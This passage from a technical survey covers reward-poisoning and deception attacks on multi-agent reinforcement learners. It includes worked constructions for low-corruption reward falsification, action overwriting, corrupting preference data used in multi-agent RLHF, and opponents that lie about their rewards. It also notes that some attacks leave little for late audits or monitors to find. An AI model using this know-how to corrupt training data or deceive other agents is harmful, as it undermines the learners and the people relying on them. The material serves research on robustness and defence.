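| Down | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

The column player always prefers left, so the row player chooses up. This is the only Nash equilibrium, so an attacker who wants it doesn't need to change any rewards. A calculation based on dominance would still require a change, because the row player is indifferent when the column player chooses right.

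An attacker may be able to do harm with a smaller change to the rewards than it takes to make the chosen equilibrium unique. The smaller change might create a second equilibrium that learners sometimes reach, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt a team doesn't need to control what the team ends up doing.

In a dataset, the total change an attacker must make also depends on how many records need altering. In the corridor, reporting a collision as +1 instead of −10 takes a change of 11 per record. A dataset with 500 collisions requires a total change of 5,500, but one with five requires only 55. Rare events therefore take the least total change to falsify, and they are often the dangerous ones. A defender can check those records individually or collect more of them in a simulator. Learners that allow for the uncertainty of small samples also help, because the attacker then has to create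 a larger gap.

### The same calculation for a benevolent designer

This mathematics doesn't depend on the modifier's intentions. Garrido-Merchán describes mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome, as reward design seen from the other side. Wu's example is the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if someone volunteers. In every deterministic equilibrium some players leave the work to others, but a designer may want all of them to volunteer.

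*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the idea to competing transport operators. The designer can promise payments that depend on what the operators do, but it can't forbid anything. It chooses the payments so that the desired action is dominant for each operator, so no operator has to predict what the others will do.

Most of these promises cost nothing, because the situations they cover never arise. The designer only has to pay each player what they could gain by deviating alone from the desired outcome. If each of three players would save 1 by not volunteering while the others do, getting all three to volunteer costs 3, plus a little extra to break ties. If the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, the designer only pays what it takes to break ties. A designer who can also impose fines may pay nothing, since a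 large enough fine for not volunteering gets everyone to volunteer and never has to be collected.

A designer may also want an equilibrium that people can find easily. Wu and colleagues take a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors in which the best policy uses three actions with probability 1/9 each and two with probability 1/3 each. Changing two entries of the table by 2 each makes it optimal to pick all five actions equally often.

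## Measuring how much reward corruption learners can tolerate

Agents that learn online receive a new reward after every action, so an attacker can adapt its manipulation to what they do. The usual measure of corruption is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards over T rounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the corruption that learners can tolerate, and a proof of robustness gives a lower bound.

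Most results concern how fast this total has to grow with the number of rounds, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the attacker has to keep corrupting rewards by the same average amount per round. If it grows more slowly, for example as √T, the average corruption per round shrinks towards zero. This report calls an attack sublinear if its total grows more slowly than T.

### Paying only for deviations

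Ma and colleagues use two rules to design attacks that need little reward corruption. The attacker never changes the rewards for the target joint action, and it makes every other action worse for the player who takes it. No-regret learners then deviate from the target less and less often, and the attacker only has to change the rewards when they do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two prisoners can each stay silent or confess. The table gives their years in prison, with the attacker's changes after the arrows. The attacker wants both to stay silent.

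| | B silent | B confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A silent | 2, 2 | 5, 1 → 1.5, 2.5 |
| A confesses | 1, 5 → 2.5, 1.5 | 4, 4 |

Confessing originally saved a prisoner one year whatever the other did. After the attack it costs at least half a year.

For n players, let ℓᵢ be player i's loss when everyone plays the target, d the number of players who choose their target action, and w the distance from ℓᵢ to the nearest limit on losses. The attacker reports

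ℓᵢ − (1 − d/n)w if player i chooses its target action, and ℓᵢ + (d/n)w if it doesn't.

Every deviation then leaves the player exactly (1 − 1/n)w worse off, whatever the others do. (In the table the attacker leaves "4, 4" unchanged because confessing is already bad enough there.) A player's regret is therefore at least (1 − 1/n)w times the number of its deviations. If regret grows as √T, so do the number of deviations and the attacker's total.

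Ma and colleagues simulated the attack on players who use EXP3.P. The last column multiplies the change per round by the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Both silent | Change per round | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 7,100 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.09 | 90,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.03 | 300,000 |

A low-corruption attack in this sense can still involve a lot of lying. The total keeps growing, and it is proportionally largest at the start, when a monitor is most likely to notice it.

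The two rules conflict if the target already gives some player the worst possible outcome, since the attacker can't make deviating any worse. An attacker who wants one player to choose rock and the other paper faces this conflict, because rock loses to paper. In Ma and colleagues' solution, the attacker reports a better result for the target at first and gradually moves it towards the true one. If the target's advantage shrinks as t^(−1/4), it adds up to about T^(3/4) over T rounds, which is more than the √T of regret that the learners can accumulate. Both the number of deviations and the total change to the rewards then grow as T^(3/4). In a simulation with a slightly different rate, the players chose the target in 88% of ten million rounds.

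The attack worked equally well when the attacker reported only wins and losses, chosen at random to give the right averages. Rejecting invalid rewards therefore doesn't stop an attacker who has many rounds.

In a repeated game with only one state, an attacker can reach any target with little reward corruption, provided the learners' no-regret guarantee also holds when rewards change over time.

### How future states can protect learners

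In a Markov game, a deviation can also lead to a better state, and a false reward may not offset that gain. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can change rewards, overwrite actions, or both. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each overwritten action adds 1 to the attack cost.

Their example has two agents and two steps. Each agent cooperates or defects, and both get the same reward.

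| | Both defect | One defects | Both cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 (first step) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| State 2 (second step) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| State 3 (second step) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both agents defect in state 1, they move to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. Any other pair of actions reverses these probabilities. The attacker wants both agents to defect in every state.

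Overwriting actions alone gives the agents no reason to prefer defecting in state 2. Mutual defection has the lowest reward there, 0.1, so replacing a deviator's action can never leave that agent with less.

False rewards are not enough either. Following the target is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. If one agent deviates by cooperating in state 1, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for that step, but the agents will probably reach state 3, where defecting earns 0.9. The deviation is therefore worth 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The attacker could also falsify the rewards in state 3, but agents who follow the target visit that state too, so the total corruption would grow in proportion to T.

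Combining the two works. Whenever an agent deviates, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The deviation no longer affects the next state, so it is worth 0 + 0.18 instead of 0.38. In general, each deviation costs the agent the reward it would have had for complying. If R(T) bounds each agent's regret and r_min is the smallest expected reward for complying, the n agents deviate at most

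n × R(T) / r_min

times in total, and the attack costs at most twice that. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the learning algorithm. If r_min is 0, the argument fails.

Since the attacker overwrites every deviation, the environment receives the target actions from the first step. Learning only determines how soon the attacker can stop interfering. In a simulation of ten million episodes, the cost of the combined attack grew more slowly than T, while the costs of reward-only and action-only attacks grew in proportion to T.

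Liu and Lai's impossibility results apply to attackers without memory. An attacker who remembers a deviation in state 1 could report 0 for the rest of that episode, and would change no rewards when the agents comply. Deviating would then be worth 0 over the whole episode, which would mislead a learner that compares episode totals. The attack would work less well on a learner that keeps one estimate for state 3, because most visits to that state follow compliance and show the true reward.

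For some targets, overwriting actions or changing rewards is enough on its own. Overwriting actions works if every state has a joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. Changing rewards works if the target's immediate reward is large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain later by deviating.

An attacker may know what it wants to achieve but not which joint policy achieves it. Liu and Lai let this attacker test policies for K^(2/3) of the K episodes by overwriting every action. During this period it always reports a reward of 1, so the agents learn nothing about which actions are better. It then installs the best policy it has found. The total amount of manipulation also grows as K^(2/3).

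Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same pattern for a single learner. If the attacker can report rewards of any size, false rewards alone can install any target with total manipulation of about √T. If reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1, some targets require the combined attack, which also takes about √T total manipulation. Rejecting rewards outside the normal range therefore prevents an attacker who cannot overwrite actions from installing some targets, but not others.

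Rangi and colleagues also show that the combined attack uses close to the least corruption possible. They point to the learner BARBAR-RL, whose regret is at most about √T + C² when the total corruption is C. If C grows more slowly than √T, its regret grows more slowly than T, so it cannot keep following a clearly worse policy. For single learners with regret of order √T, the corruption that suffices for an attack and the corruption that a robust learner can tolerate are therefore both about √T.

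### Falsifying one agent's rewards

The attacks so far change the rewards of every agent that deviates. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, show that it can be enough to falsify what one agent observes. They study games in which actions are continuous quantities and each agent sees only its own utility (its reward). The games are *strongly monotone*, which means that for any two joint actions x and x′,

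Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β‖x′ − x‖²

where vᵢ is the derivative of agent i's utility with respect to its own action and β is positive. Such a game has a single Nash equilibrium, and several algorithms are guaranteed to converge to it.

Suppose two firms produce quantities x₁ and x₂ at no cost and sell them at a price of 12 − x₁ − x₂. In equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. The attacker wants firm 1 to produce 1.5 less than its true best response. The attacker therefore reports to firm 1 the profit it would have made by producing 1.5 more, minus 2.25. The firms then converge to quantities of 2 and 5 and earn 10 and 25.

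At this new equilibrium the attacker doesn't have to lie, because firm 1's true profit is 10 and the reported profit is also 10. Firm 1 would do better by producing 3.5, which would earn 12.25, but if it tries this the attacker reports 7.75. The correction of 2.25 is there to make the two profits equal at the new equilibrium. In general, the attacker reports

uₖ(xₖ + δ, x₋ₖ) + uₖ(b − δ, x₋ₖ) − uₖ(b, x₋ₖ)

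where uₖ is the victim's true utility, b its true best response to the others, and δ the size of the shift. The lies shrink as play converges. An audit late in the process would find almost nothing wrong.

If the distance from the equilibrium normally shrinks as t^(−α) in the mean-square sense, the attack's total cost grows no faster than

T^(1 − 2α/3)

The best possible α in this setting is 1/4, which gives a total corruption of T^(5/6). This grows only slightly slower than T, so the average lie shrinks by just a factor of ten when T grows a millionfold. The attacker also has to know the victim's utility function and see everyone's actions. It cannot freely choose the new equilibrium, but it can roughly predict the equilibrium's location if it knows how the agents' utilities interact.

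Solving the linear market with n firms directly shows that the attack lowers the victim's output by 2nδ/(n + 1), which approaches 2δ as n grows, unless the output reaches zero first. The market's total output falls by only 2δ/(n + 1). Yao and colleagues' lower bound on the shift falls as 1/n, so it understates the effect on the victim in large markets.

Fast convergence reduces the total corruption this attack needs, because the lies shrink sooner. Yao and colleagues show that slower convergence can help. They modify MD-SCB, an algorithm with the best possible convergence rate, so that its learning rate falls faster. The slower versions still converge to the true equilibrium if the total corruption stays below order T^(1 − α), even if the attacker falsifies several agents' utilities.

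| Convergence rate α | Increase in rounds needed to halve the error | MD-SCB tolerates totals below | The one-agent attack needs at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16 times | T^0.75 | T^0.83 |
| 0.15 | 102 times | T^0.85 | T^0.90 |
| 0.05 | about a million times | T^0.95 | T^0.97 |

The gap between the last two columns is an open problem, but the table is enough to prove that faster algorithms tolerate less corruption. Total corruption of order T^0.84 can mislead every algorithm with α = 0.25, but MD-SCB with α = 0.15 withstands it. To use this defence, the designer has to estimate the attacker's budget in advance. The slowest versions would also take far too long in practice.

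### A test for cheap attacks

Some targets are out of reach for an attacker with a limited budget even if the learner has no special defence. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for this in linear MDPs with one agent. The reward at step h is again a linear function of d known features, ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩. The attacker looks for false parameters θ†_h that make the target policy π† better than every alternative by the largest possible margin ι:

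maximise ι subject to

1. Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ ι + Q†_h(s, a) for every other action a
2. ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ†_h⟩ = ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ_h⟩
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

The first two constraints apply at every step h and in every state s that the target policy can reach. Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards. The second constraint prevents the attacker from changing the reward for complying, and the third limits the size of the false rewards. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve when the states and actions can be listed.

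According to the paper's main theorem, an attack can succeed with little reward corruption if and only if the largest margin ι\* is positive. If it is positive, the learner loses at least ι\* each time it deviates from the target, so a no-regret learner rarely deviates. If it is negative, no attack with little corruption can force the target on Jin and colleagues' algorithm for linear MDPs, although some other learner might still be vulnerable to one.

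The features can protect a learner because they tie the rewards of different actions together. Suppose a robot can drive at three evenly spaced speeds and its reward is a linear function of speed. The reward for the middle speed is always the average of the other two, so no false parameters can make it the best.

The theorem is wrong for some problems in which ι\* is exactly 0. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their proof also works if the third constraint instead limits how much each reward can change. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a target with reward 0 and an alternative with reward 0.5, and the attacker can change any reward by at most 0.5. It can lower the alternative's reward to 0, which creates a tie, so ι\* = 0. If it also adds T^(−1/4) to the target's reward, a learner whose regret is √T deviates at most T^(3/4) times, and the total cost is of order T^(3/4),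 which is sublinear in T. This is essentially Ma and colleagues' solution for targets with the worst outcome. The middle speed also has ι\* = 0 if the attacker can make the rewards for all three speeds equal, but no similar method works there. A margin of 0 therefore doesn't determine whether an attack with sublinear cost exists.

The researchers also applied the test to three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, after training neural networks to approximate them as linear MDPs. The attack reached its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure. But different training runs produced different approximations of the same task, some vulnerable and some robust, so the test does not establish whether the task itself is vulnerable.

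Nobody has yet established a multi-agent counterpart. An evaluator can fix all agents but one at the target and apply the test to the remaining agent, which then faces an MDP. In Liu and Lai's example, with rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a margin of 0.38 − 0.82 = −0.44, so false rewards of this kind cannot even make mutual defection an equilibrium. A positive margin for every agent would show only that the target can become a strict equilibrium. A full counterpart would have to rule out all other equilibria, including coarse correlated ones, and show that learners resist when the test fails.

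### What a fixed dataset can guarantee

Online attacks need little corruption because the victims generate the data they learn from. As they deviate less often, the attacker has fewer rewards to falsify, even if it falsifies the reward for every deviation. If the agents kept deviating in 1% of rounds, the attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards, and the total corruption would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A dataset recorded in advance can also force the attacker to use a lot of corruption if it contains enough deviations.

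Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for learning from preference data that an attacker has partly corrupted. Each record contains two episodes of play and, for each agent, a label that says which episode is better for that agent. If the agent's true total reward is R in the first episode and R′ in the second, the first episode is labelled better with probability 1/(1 + e^(R′ − R)). The attacker sees all m records and can replace a fraction ε of them with arbitrary records. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) studied the same threat for a single agent.

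The guarantees limit the Nash gap, which adds up what each agent could gain by deviating alone:

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)]

A Nash equilibrium has a gap of 0. The smallest achievable gap depends on the *coverage* of the data, meaning which behaviour the uncorrupted records contain. The game is linear, as in the previous test, but uses features of the joint action.

*Uniform coverage* requires the records to carry information about every direction in feature space. At each step, the matrix E[φφᵀ], with the expectation taken over the recorded play, must have no eigenvalue below some ξ > 0. In a tabular game, this means every combination of state and joint action must occur with probability at least ξ. A similar condition applies to the difference in features between the two episodes in a record, since the labels only compare episodes.

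As written, the second condition can never hold. Both episodes have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how they compare, and the constant cannot be inferred from the labels. The problem seems fixable, because the constant doesn't affect the Nash gap either, so covering the remaining directions should be enough.

*Unilateral coverage* only requires the records to cover one Nash equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. For ten robots with five actions each and a deterministic equilibrium, that is 41 joint actions per state instead of 9,765,625. Records of the equilibrium alone would not be enough, because they don't show whether an agent would gain by deviating.

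Under uniform coverage, the part of the gap caused by corruption is of order ε^(1−o(1)), which is almost proportional to ε. Under unilateral coverage it is of order √ε, so halving it requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. With 1% of the records corrupted, √ε is 0.1. Collecting more records does not reduce this part of the gap if the attacker still corrupts the same fraction. Nobody knows whether √ε is the best possible order under unilateral coverage.

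These rates leave out large constants. Both bounds grow with the number of agents and get worse as coverage gets thinner. The bound for uniform coverage also contains a factor of e^H, which is about 22,000 for a ten-step game, so it is too loose to be useful for long games unless ε is tiny.

### From a guarantee to an algorithm

All of Nika and colleagues' methods first estimate each agent's rewards with a procedure that discards the worst-fitting records. They then compute a cautious estimate of the gap and search for a policy that makes it small. For Nash equilibria, this search compares every joint policy, which no computer can do for a game of realistic size. The two Nash results therefore guarantee statistically that the corrupted data still contain enough information to find a good policy, but they don't provide a practical way to find it.

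The third method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. It works backwards from the last step and simulates no-regret learners playing against each other at each step, which avoids the search through all policies.

| Solution | Coverage | Gap due to corruption | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | Intractable |
| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | √ε | Intractable |
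| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | √ε | Quasi-polynomial |

Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size but more slowly than an exponential. Here the running time contains the term

(nd)^(log(1/ε))

for n agents and d features. If nd = 100 and the logarithm is natural, this is about 1.6 billion for ε = 1% and about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.01%. A defender can save time by assuming more corruption than it expects, at the price of a weaker guarantee. Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so it is unclear how the method performs in practice.

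An attacker can also succeed when the gap is small. In the corridor with two robots, "A first" and "B first" both have a gap of 0, so a few false records could determine which one the robots choose without violating the guarantee.

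## Facing an opponent that misstates its own rewards

An opponent can manipulate a victim by misleading it about the opponent's goals, which the victim uses to predict what the opponent will do. The opponent doesn't need to tamper with the victim's sensors or rewards. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inception attack and gives the example of bidders in an auction who lie about their intended bids so that others bid less. Such lies are often easier than the reward poisoning described in the last two sections, because a victim may know its own preferences but has to learn the opponent's from outside sources.

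### A lie in a small game

In the game below, the victim chooses U or D and the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. The victim's reward comes first.

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

L is better for the attacker whatever the victim does. A victim who knows this plays D, and both earn 1. This is the game's only equilibrium.

Now suppose the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker earns 1 from R and 0 from L. The victim expects R and plays U, hoping to earn 1. The attacker plays L, earns 5 and leaves the victim with 0. The attacker profits only by acting against the rewards it claimed, since it would earn 0 if it played R.

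This game adapts one by McMahan and colleagues, which gives the attacker a reward of 0 at "D, L". With that reward, the attacker is indifferent when the victim plays D, so their game has many equilibria instead of the single one they describe.

### What the victim believes and how the attacker replies

The victim knows its own reward function R₁ and has been told a false reward function R₂† for the attacker. It uses R₂† to form a belief set Πᵇ(R₂†) of the policies it thinks the attacker might play. A naive victim's set contains a single policy, while a victim that completely distrusts the claim includes every policy. Another victim might include the policies that the attacker could play in an equilibrium of the game with rewards R₁ and R₂†.

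The victim then prepares for the worst policy in its belief set:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ ∈ Πᵇ(R₂†) of V₁(π₁, π₂)

Let Π₁\* be the set of policies that achieve this maximum. The attacker knows R₁ and how the victim forms its beliefs, so it can work out Π₁\*. It can't tell which of these policies the victim will choose, so it also prepares for the worst:

max over π₂ of min over π₁ ∈ Π₁\* of V₂(π₁, π₂)

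Here V₂ uses the attacker's true rewards, and π₂ doesn't have to be in the belief set. The best inception attack is the R₂† that maximises this value.

### Two linear programs

For a game with one round, let A(x, y) and B(x, y) be the expected rewards of the victim and the attacker when the victim's action probabilities are x and the attacker's are y. Suppose the belief set consists of K strategies y₁, …, y_K and all mixtures of them. The victim solves

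maximise z subject to A(x, y_k) ≥ z for every k

Checking the K strategies is enough, because a mixture can't be worse for the victim than the worst strategy in it. If z\* is the solution, the victim may choose any x for which A(x, y_k) ≥ z\* for every k.

For a fixed y, the attacker's worst case is the smallest B(x, y) among these x. Finding it is also a linear program, but the attacker wants to choose y to maximise that minimum. Duality turns this into a single maximisation. The attacker looks for weights w_k ≥ 0 and a number α such that, for every victim action i,

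B(i, y) ≥ Σ_k w_k A(i, y_k) − α

Averaging both sides over the victim's actions shows that the attacker earns at least z\* Σ_k w_k − α, because each A(x, y_k) is at least z\*. By linear programming duality, the highest floor of this kind equals the minimum. The attacker can therefore choose y, w and α together:

maximise z\* Σ_k w_k − α subject to the inequality above for every i

In the example, take a victim who thinks any mixture of L and R is possible. Its best choice is to play U and D with equal probability, so z\* = 1/2. If the attacker plays L with probability q, its constraints are

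5q ≥ w_R − α and q ≥ w_L − α

Averaging the two gives 3q ≥ (w_L + w_R)/2 − α. The attacker wants to maximise the right-hand side, and it reaches the maximum of 3 by always playing L.

The attacker knows A, so it can solve the victim's program. Both programs take polynomial time to solve if K is not too large. In a finite-horizon Markov game, the attacker uses backward induction and solves the two programs in every state, with Q-values in place of A and B.

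This procedure assumes that the victim acts sensibly in every state, including states it thinks the attacker will never bring about. An attacker that drops its pretence may lead the victim into one of those states. The proof in *Inception* uses this assumption without stating it.

### Finding the best lie

So far the false rewards have been fixed, but the attacker can choose from infinitely many, and each may produce a different belief set. McMahan and colleagues therefore consider only false rewards that make one attacker policy strictly dominant. Any victim that assumes its opponent is rational then believes the attacker will play exactly that policy, however cautious the victim is otherwise.

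The attacker can therefore choose which policy to fake instead of which rewards to claim. Only deterministic policies can be strictly dominant, so in a game with one round the attacker tries each of its m actions. For each action, it computes the victim's best response and its own best reply to that response, then fakes the action that earns it the most. In the example, faking L earns it 1 and faking R earns it 5.

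The attacker can easily invent suitable rewards by claiming a small bonus ι whenever it takes the faked action and nothing otherwise. McMahan and colleagues use larger bonuses at earlier steps, but a constant bonus is enough because it makes the attacker's claimed future rewards the same in every state.

The result is the best lie of this kind, but a different kind may earn the attacker more. Suppose the victim has a third action, C, which always earns the victim 0.6 and the attacker 10. C is not the best response to L or to R, so no dominant lie can make the victim play it, and the best dominant lie still earns the attacker 5. If the attacker instead claims to be indifferent between L and R, the victim has to allow for every mixture of them. C now has the highest guaranteed reward, so the victim plays it and the attacker earns 10. McMahan and colleagues mention an extension to several equally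 dominant actions, which would find this lie. However, m actions have 2^m − 1 non-empty subsets, so trying them all is slow when m is large.

In Markov games, McMahan and colleagues choose the faked action in each state by backward induction, and their Theorem 3 states that this finds the best dominant lie in polynomial time. But backward induction has the same weakness here as in the defence problem, because a lie about a later step also affects what the victim does earlier. Suppose the victim first decides whether to stay out, which earns it 1 and the attacker 0, or to enter the following game:

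| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U | −1, 10 | 2, 0 |
| D | 0, 11 | 1, 0 |

Once the victim has entered, it plays D if the attacker admits that it prefers L, and the attacker earns 11. If the attacker fakes a preference for R, the victim plays U and the attacker earns 10 by playing L. An attacker using backward induction therefore chooses honesty. The victim then expects 0 from entering, so it stays out and the attacker earns nothing. If the attacker had faked a preference for R, the victim would have expected 2 and entered, and the attacker would have earned 10.

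If entering leads at random to one of many such games, the attacker has to find the set of lies that lets it give up the least while still making entering attractive. This is a version of the knapsack problem, so Theorem 3 cannot hold for all Markov games unless P = NP. It holds for one-round games and for games where the victim's actions don't affect the next state.

### Ignoring the claim

The victim's safest reply to a claim it can't check is to ignore the claim and play its security strategy, which maximises its reward against the worst thing the attacker could do. *VISER* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), short for "Victim Is Secure, Exploiter best-Responds", predicts the outcome when the victim does this. The calculation uses the same two programs, with a belief set that contains everything the attacker can do.

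| Victim expects | Victim plays | Victim's reward | Attacker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, as the attacker claims | U | 0 | 5 |
| Anything | U and D equally often | 1/2 | 3 |
| L, which is the truth | D | 1 | 1 |

Playing U and D equally often guarantees the victim 1/2 whatever the attacker does. The victim still earns less than it would if it knew the attacker's true rewards, and the attacker earns three times its honest reward. The outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, since a victim who knew the attacker would play L would switch to D.

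The victim's guaranteed minimum is quick to compute. In tests on Markov games with ten states and ten steps, McMahan and colleagues solved both players' problems in under a minute, even when the reward tables had over a million entries. In games with random rewards, the victim tended to earn much more than this minimum. An attacker with its own goals often has no reason to choose the action that hurts the victim most.

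Partial scepticism may not help the victim at all, because a belief set protects it only if the set contains what the attacker really does. Suppose the victim in the example believes only that the attacker will play R at least 51% of the time. Its best guarantee under that belief is 0.51, from always playing U. If the attacker plays L instead, the victim earns 0, as a completely naive victim would. It switches to the even mixture only if it thinks the probability of R could be below one half.

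Repeated play lets the victim test the claim. In a ten-round game, the victim can play U until the attacker first plays L, then switch to the even mixture. It earns 10 against an opponent that really prefers R. Against a liar, it loses one round and expects at least 4.5 in total, compared with 5 for using the security strategy throughout. *Inception* assumes a victim that never revises its beliefs in this way. But if one round matters far more than the others, a patient attacker can keep up the pretence until then.

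### When the attacker has to act out the lie

Some victims learn an opponent's goals by watching how it responds. To deceive them, the opponent has to act as though its false rewards were real. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies a follower who imitates another type of player to mislead a leader who commits to a strategy first. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate any reward table.

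They prove that the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if the leader gets at least its security value, M. The leader could otherwise do better by playing its security strategy. To find its best lie, the follower solves one linear program for each of its actions j:

maximise B(x, j) subject to A(x, j) ≥ M

It then picks the best result, and can construct rewards that produce it in polynomial time.

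In the example, with the victim as leader, M = 1/2. If the victim plays U with probability x and the attacker replies with L, the victim earns 1 − x and the attacker earns 1 + 4x. The constraint limits x to 1/2, so the attacker earns at most 3. It can earn 3 by pretending that it only wants to hurt the victim, which makes the victim play its security strategy. Because the attacker has to keep up the pretence, it earns 2 less than with the original lie, and the victim keeps its 1/2.

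### Influencing training through actions

An opponent can also mislead a victim without claiming anything. If the opponent always plays R during training, the victim will learn to play U. If the victim's policy is then fixed, the opponent can switch to L.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies the training stage of such attacks. The attacker controls the victim's peer, an agent with a default policy, and looks for the smallest change to this policy that makes a target policy the victim's best response by a margin ε.

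In the simplest example, the peer chooses a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer's choice, r for doing nothing, and 0 for a mismatch. The peer normally always chooses a, and the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. With r = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the peer has to choose b a quarter of the time, which lowers the victim's expected reward for choosing a to 0.75, ε below r. With r = 0.4 the attack is impossible, because the peer must choose either a or b at least half the time, and the victim can expect at least 0.5 by choosing the same action. An outsider who could alter the victim's rewards would raise r above 1.

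In games with several states, deciding whether any such attack exists is NP-hard. The peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the constraints multiply these two effects. The problem becomes tractable if the peer's actions don't influence the transitions and every state keeps recurring under the target policy.

Mohammadi and colleagues also show that the total change in the peer's action probabilities must be at least

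(1 − γ)/2 × χ / (R_max + γV_max)

Here χ is the most the victim could gain per visit by departing from the target policy in a single state, while the peer follows its default policy. R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, and V_max is the largest value of the target policy against the default peer. A monitor that can detect changes smaller than the bound will catch every successful attack. The bound can be loose. In the example with r = 0.8, it is 0.1, while the attack needs a change of 0.5.

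For the general problem, the proposed algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes how often the victim visits each state under the current attack, then improves the attack while treating those frequencies as fixed. Each improvement can change any action probability only slightly, because larger changes would make the computed frequencies badly wrong.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse task where the victim orders stock and the attacker controls demand. The algorithm found attacks that departed considerably less from the peer's normal behaviour than simple fixed strategies did. Without the limit on each change, it often found worse attacks or none. Attacks also became harder when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time. This suggests training with several partners, so that no single one has much influence. In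 the matching example, the attacker would need to control at least a quarter of the peer's choices.

They also trained neural-network attackers in two tasks where agents move towards a goal. During training, they updated a simulated victim more often than the attacker. When the training gave enough weight to the attack's success, these attackers brought the victims closer to the target policy than simple strategies did.

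Other researchers have studied opponents that attack a victim after its training has ended. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Gleave and colleagues with the first such attacks, in which an opponent learns actions that cause the victim to fail. The paper also warns that one team member can make failures much more common just by acting at random, so an evaluator should compare a supposedly deceptive team member with a random one.

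### Misleading an opponent that keeps learning

Continued learning doesn't always protect the victim. Suppose the victim in the two-by-two game plays whichever action would have earned it most against the attacker's past choices. It plays U if it has seen more R than L, and D if it has seen more L. The attacker can predict this and always choose the action that gives the victim 0. It ends up alternating between L and R and earns 2.5 per round on average.

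A no-regret learner avoids this in the long run, because against any sequence of L and R, either always playing U or always playing D would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. By the same argument, a no-regret learner's long-run average reward is at least its security value in any repeated game with one state.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents whose behaviour depends only on how often a player has chosen each action. The "deception bonus" is the extra reward the player earns from the best sequence of actions, compared with announcing the best fixed mixture and sticking to it. In the two-by-two game this bonus is small, because an attacker who announced that it would play R just over half the time would also earn almost 2.5 per round. In other games the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when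 rewards are bounded.

When the attacker has few actions, it can compute the best sequence by tracking how often it has chosen each one. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, that takes about 500,000 table entries. With many actions, the table becomes enormous. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that getting within any constant factor of the best reward is NP-hard against the learner just described, even in zero-sum games. In their experiments with random games, the average bonus was substantial in zero-sum games but low when the players' rewards were independent.

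An opponent can also exploit how a learner explores. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) considers players who learn which direction increases their reward by making small random changes to their actions. An opponent that can see a player's changes can correlate its own with them. The player then mistakes part of the opponent's effect on its reward for the effect of its own action, and learns the wrong direction. The error depends on the correlation between the two players' changes, so keeping the random numbers secret prevents this attack.
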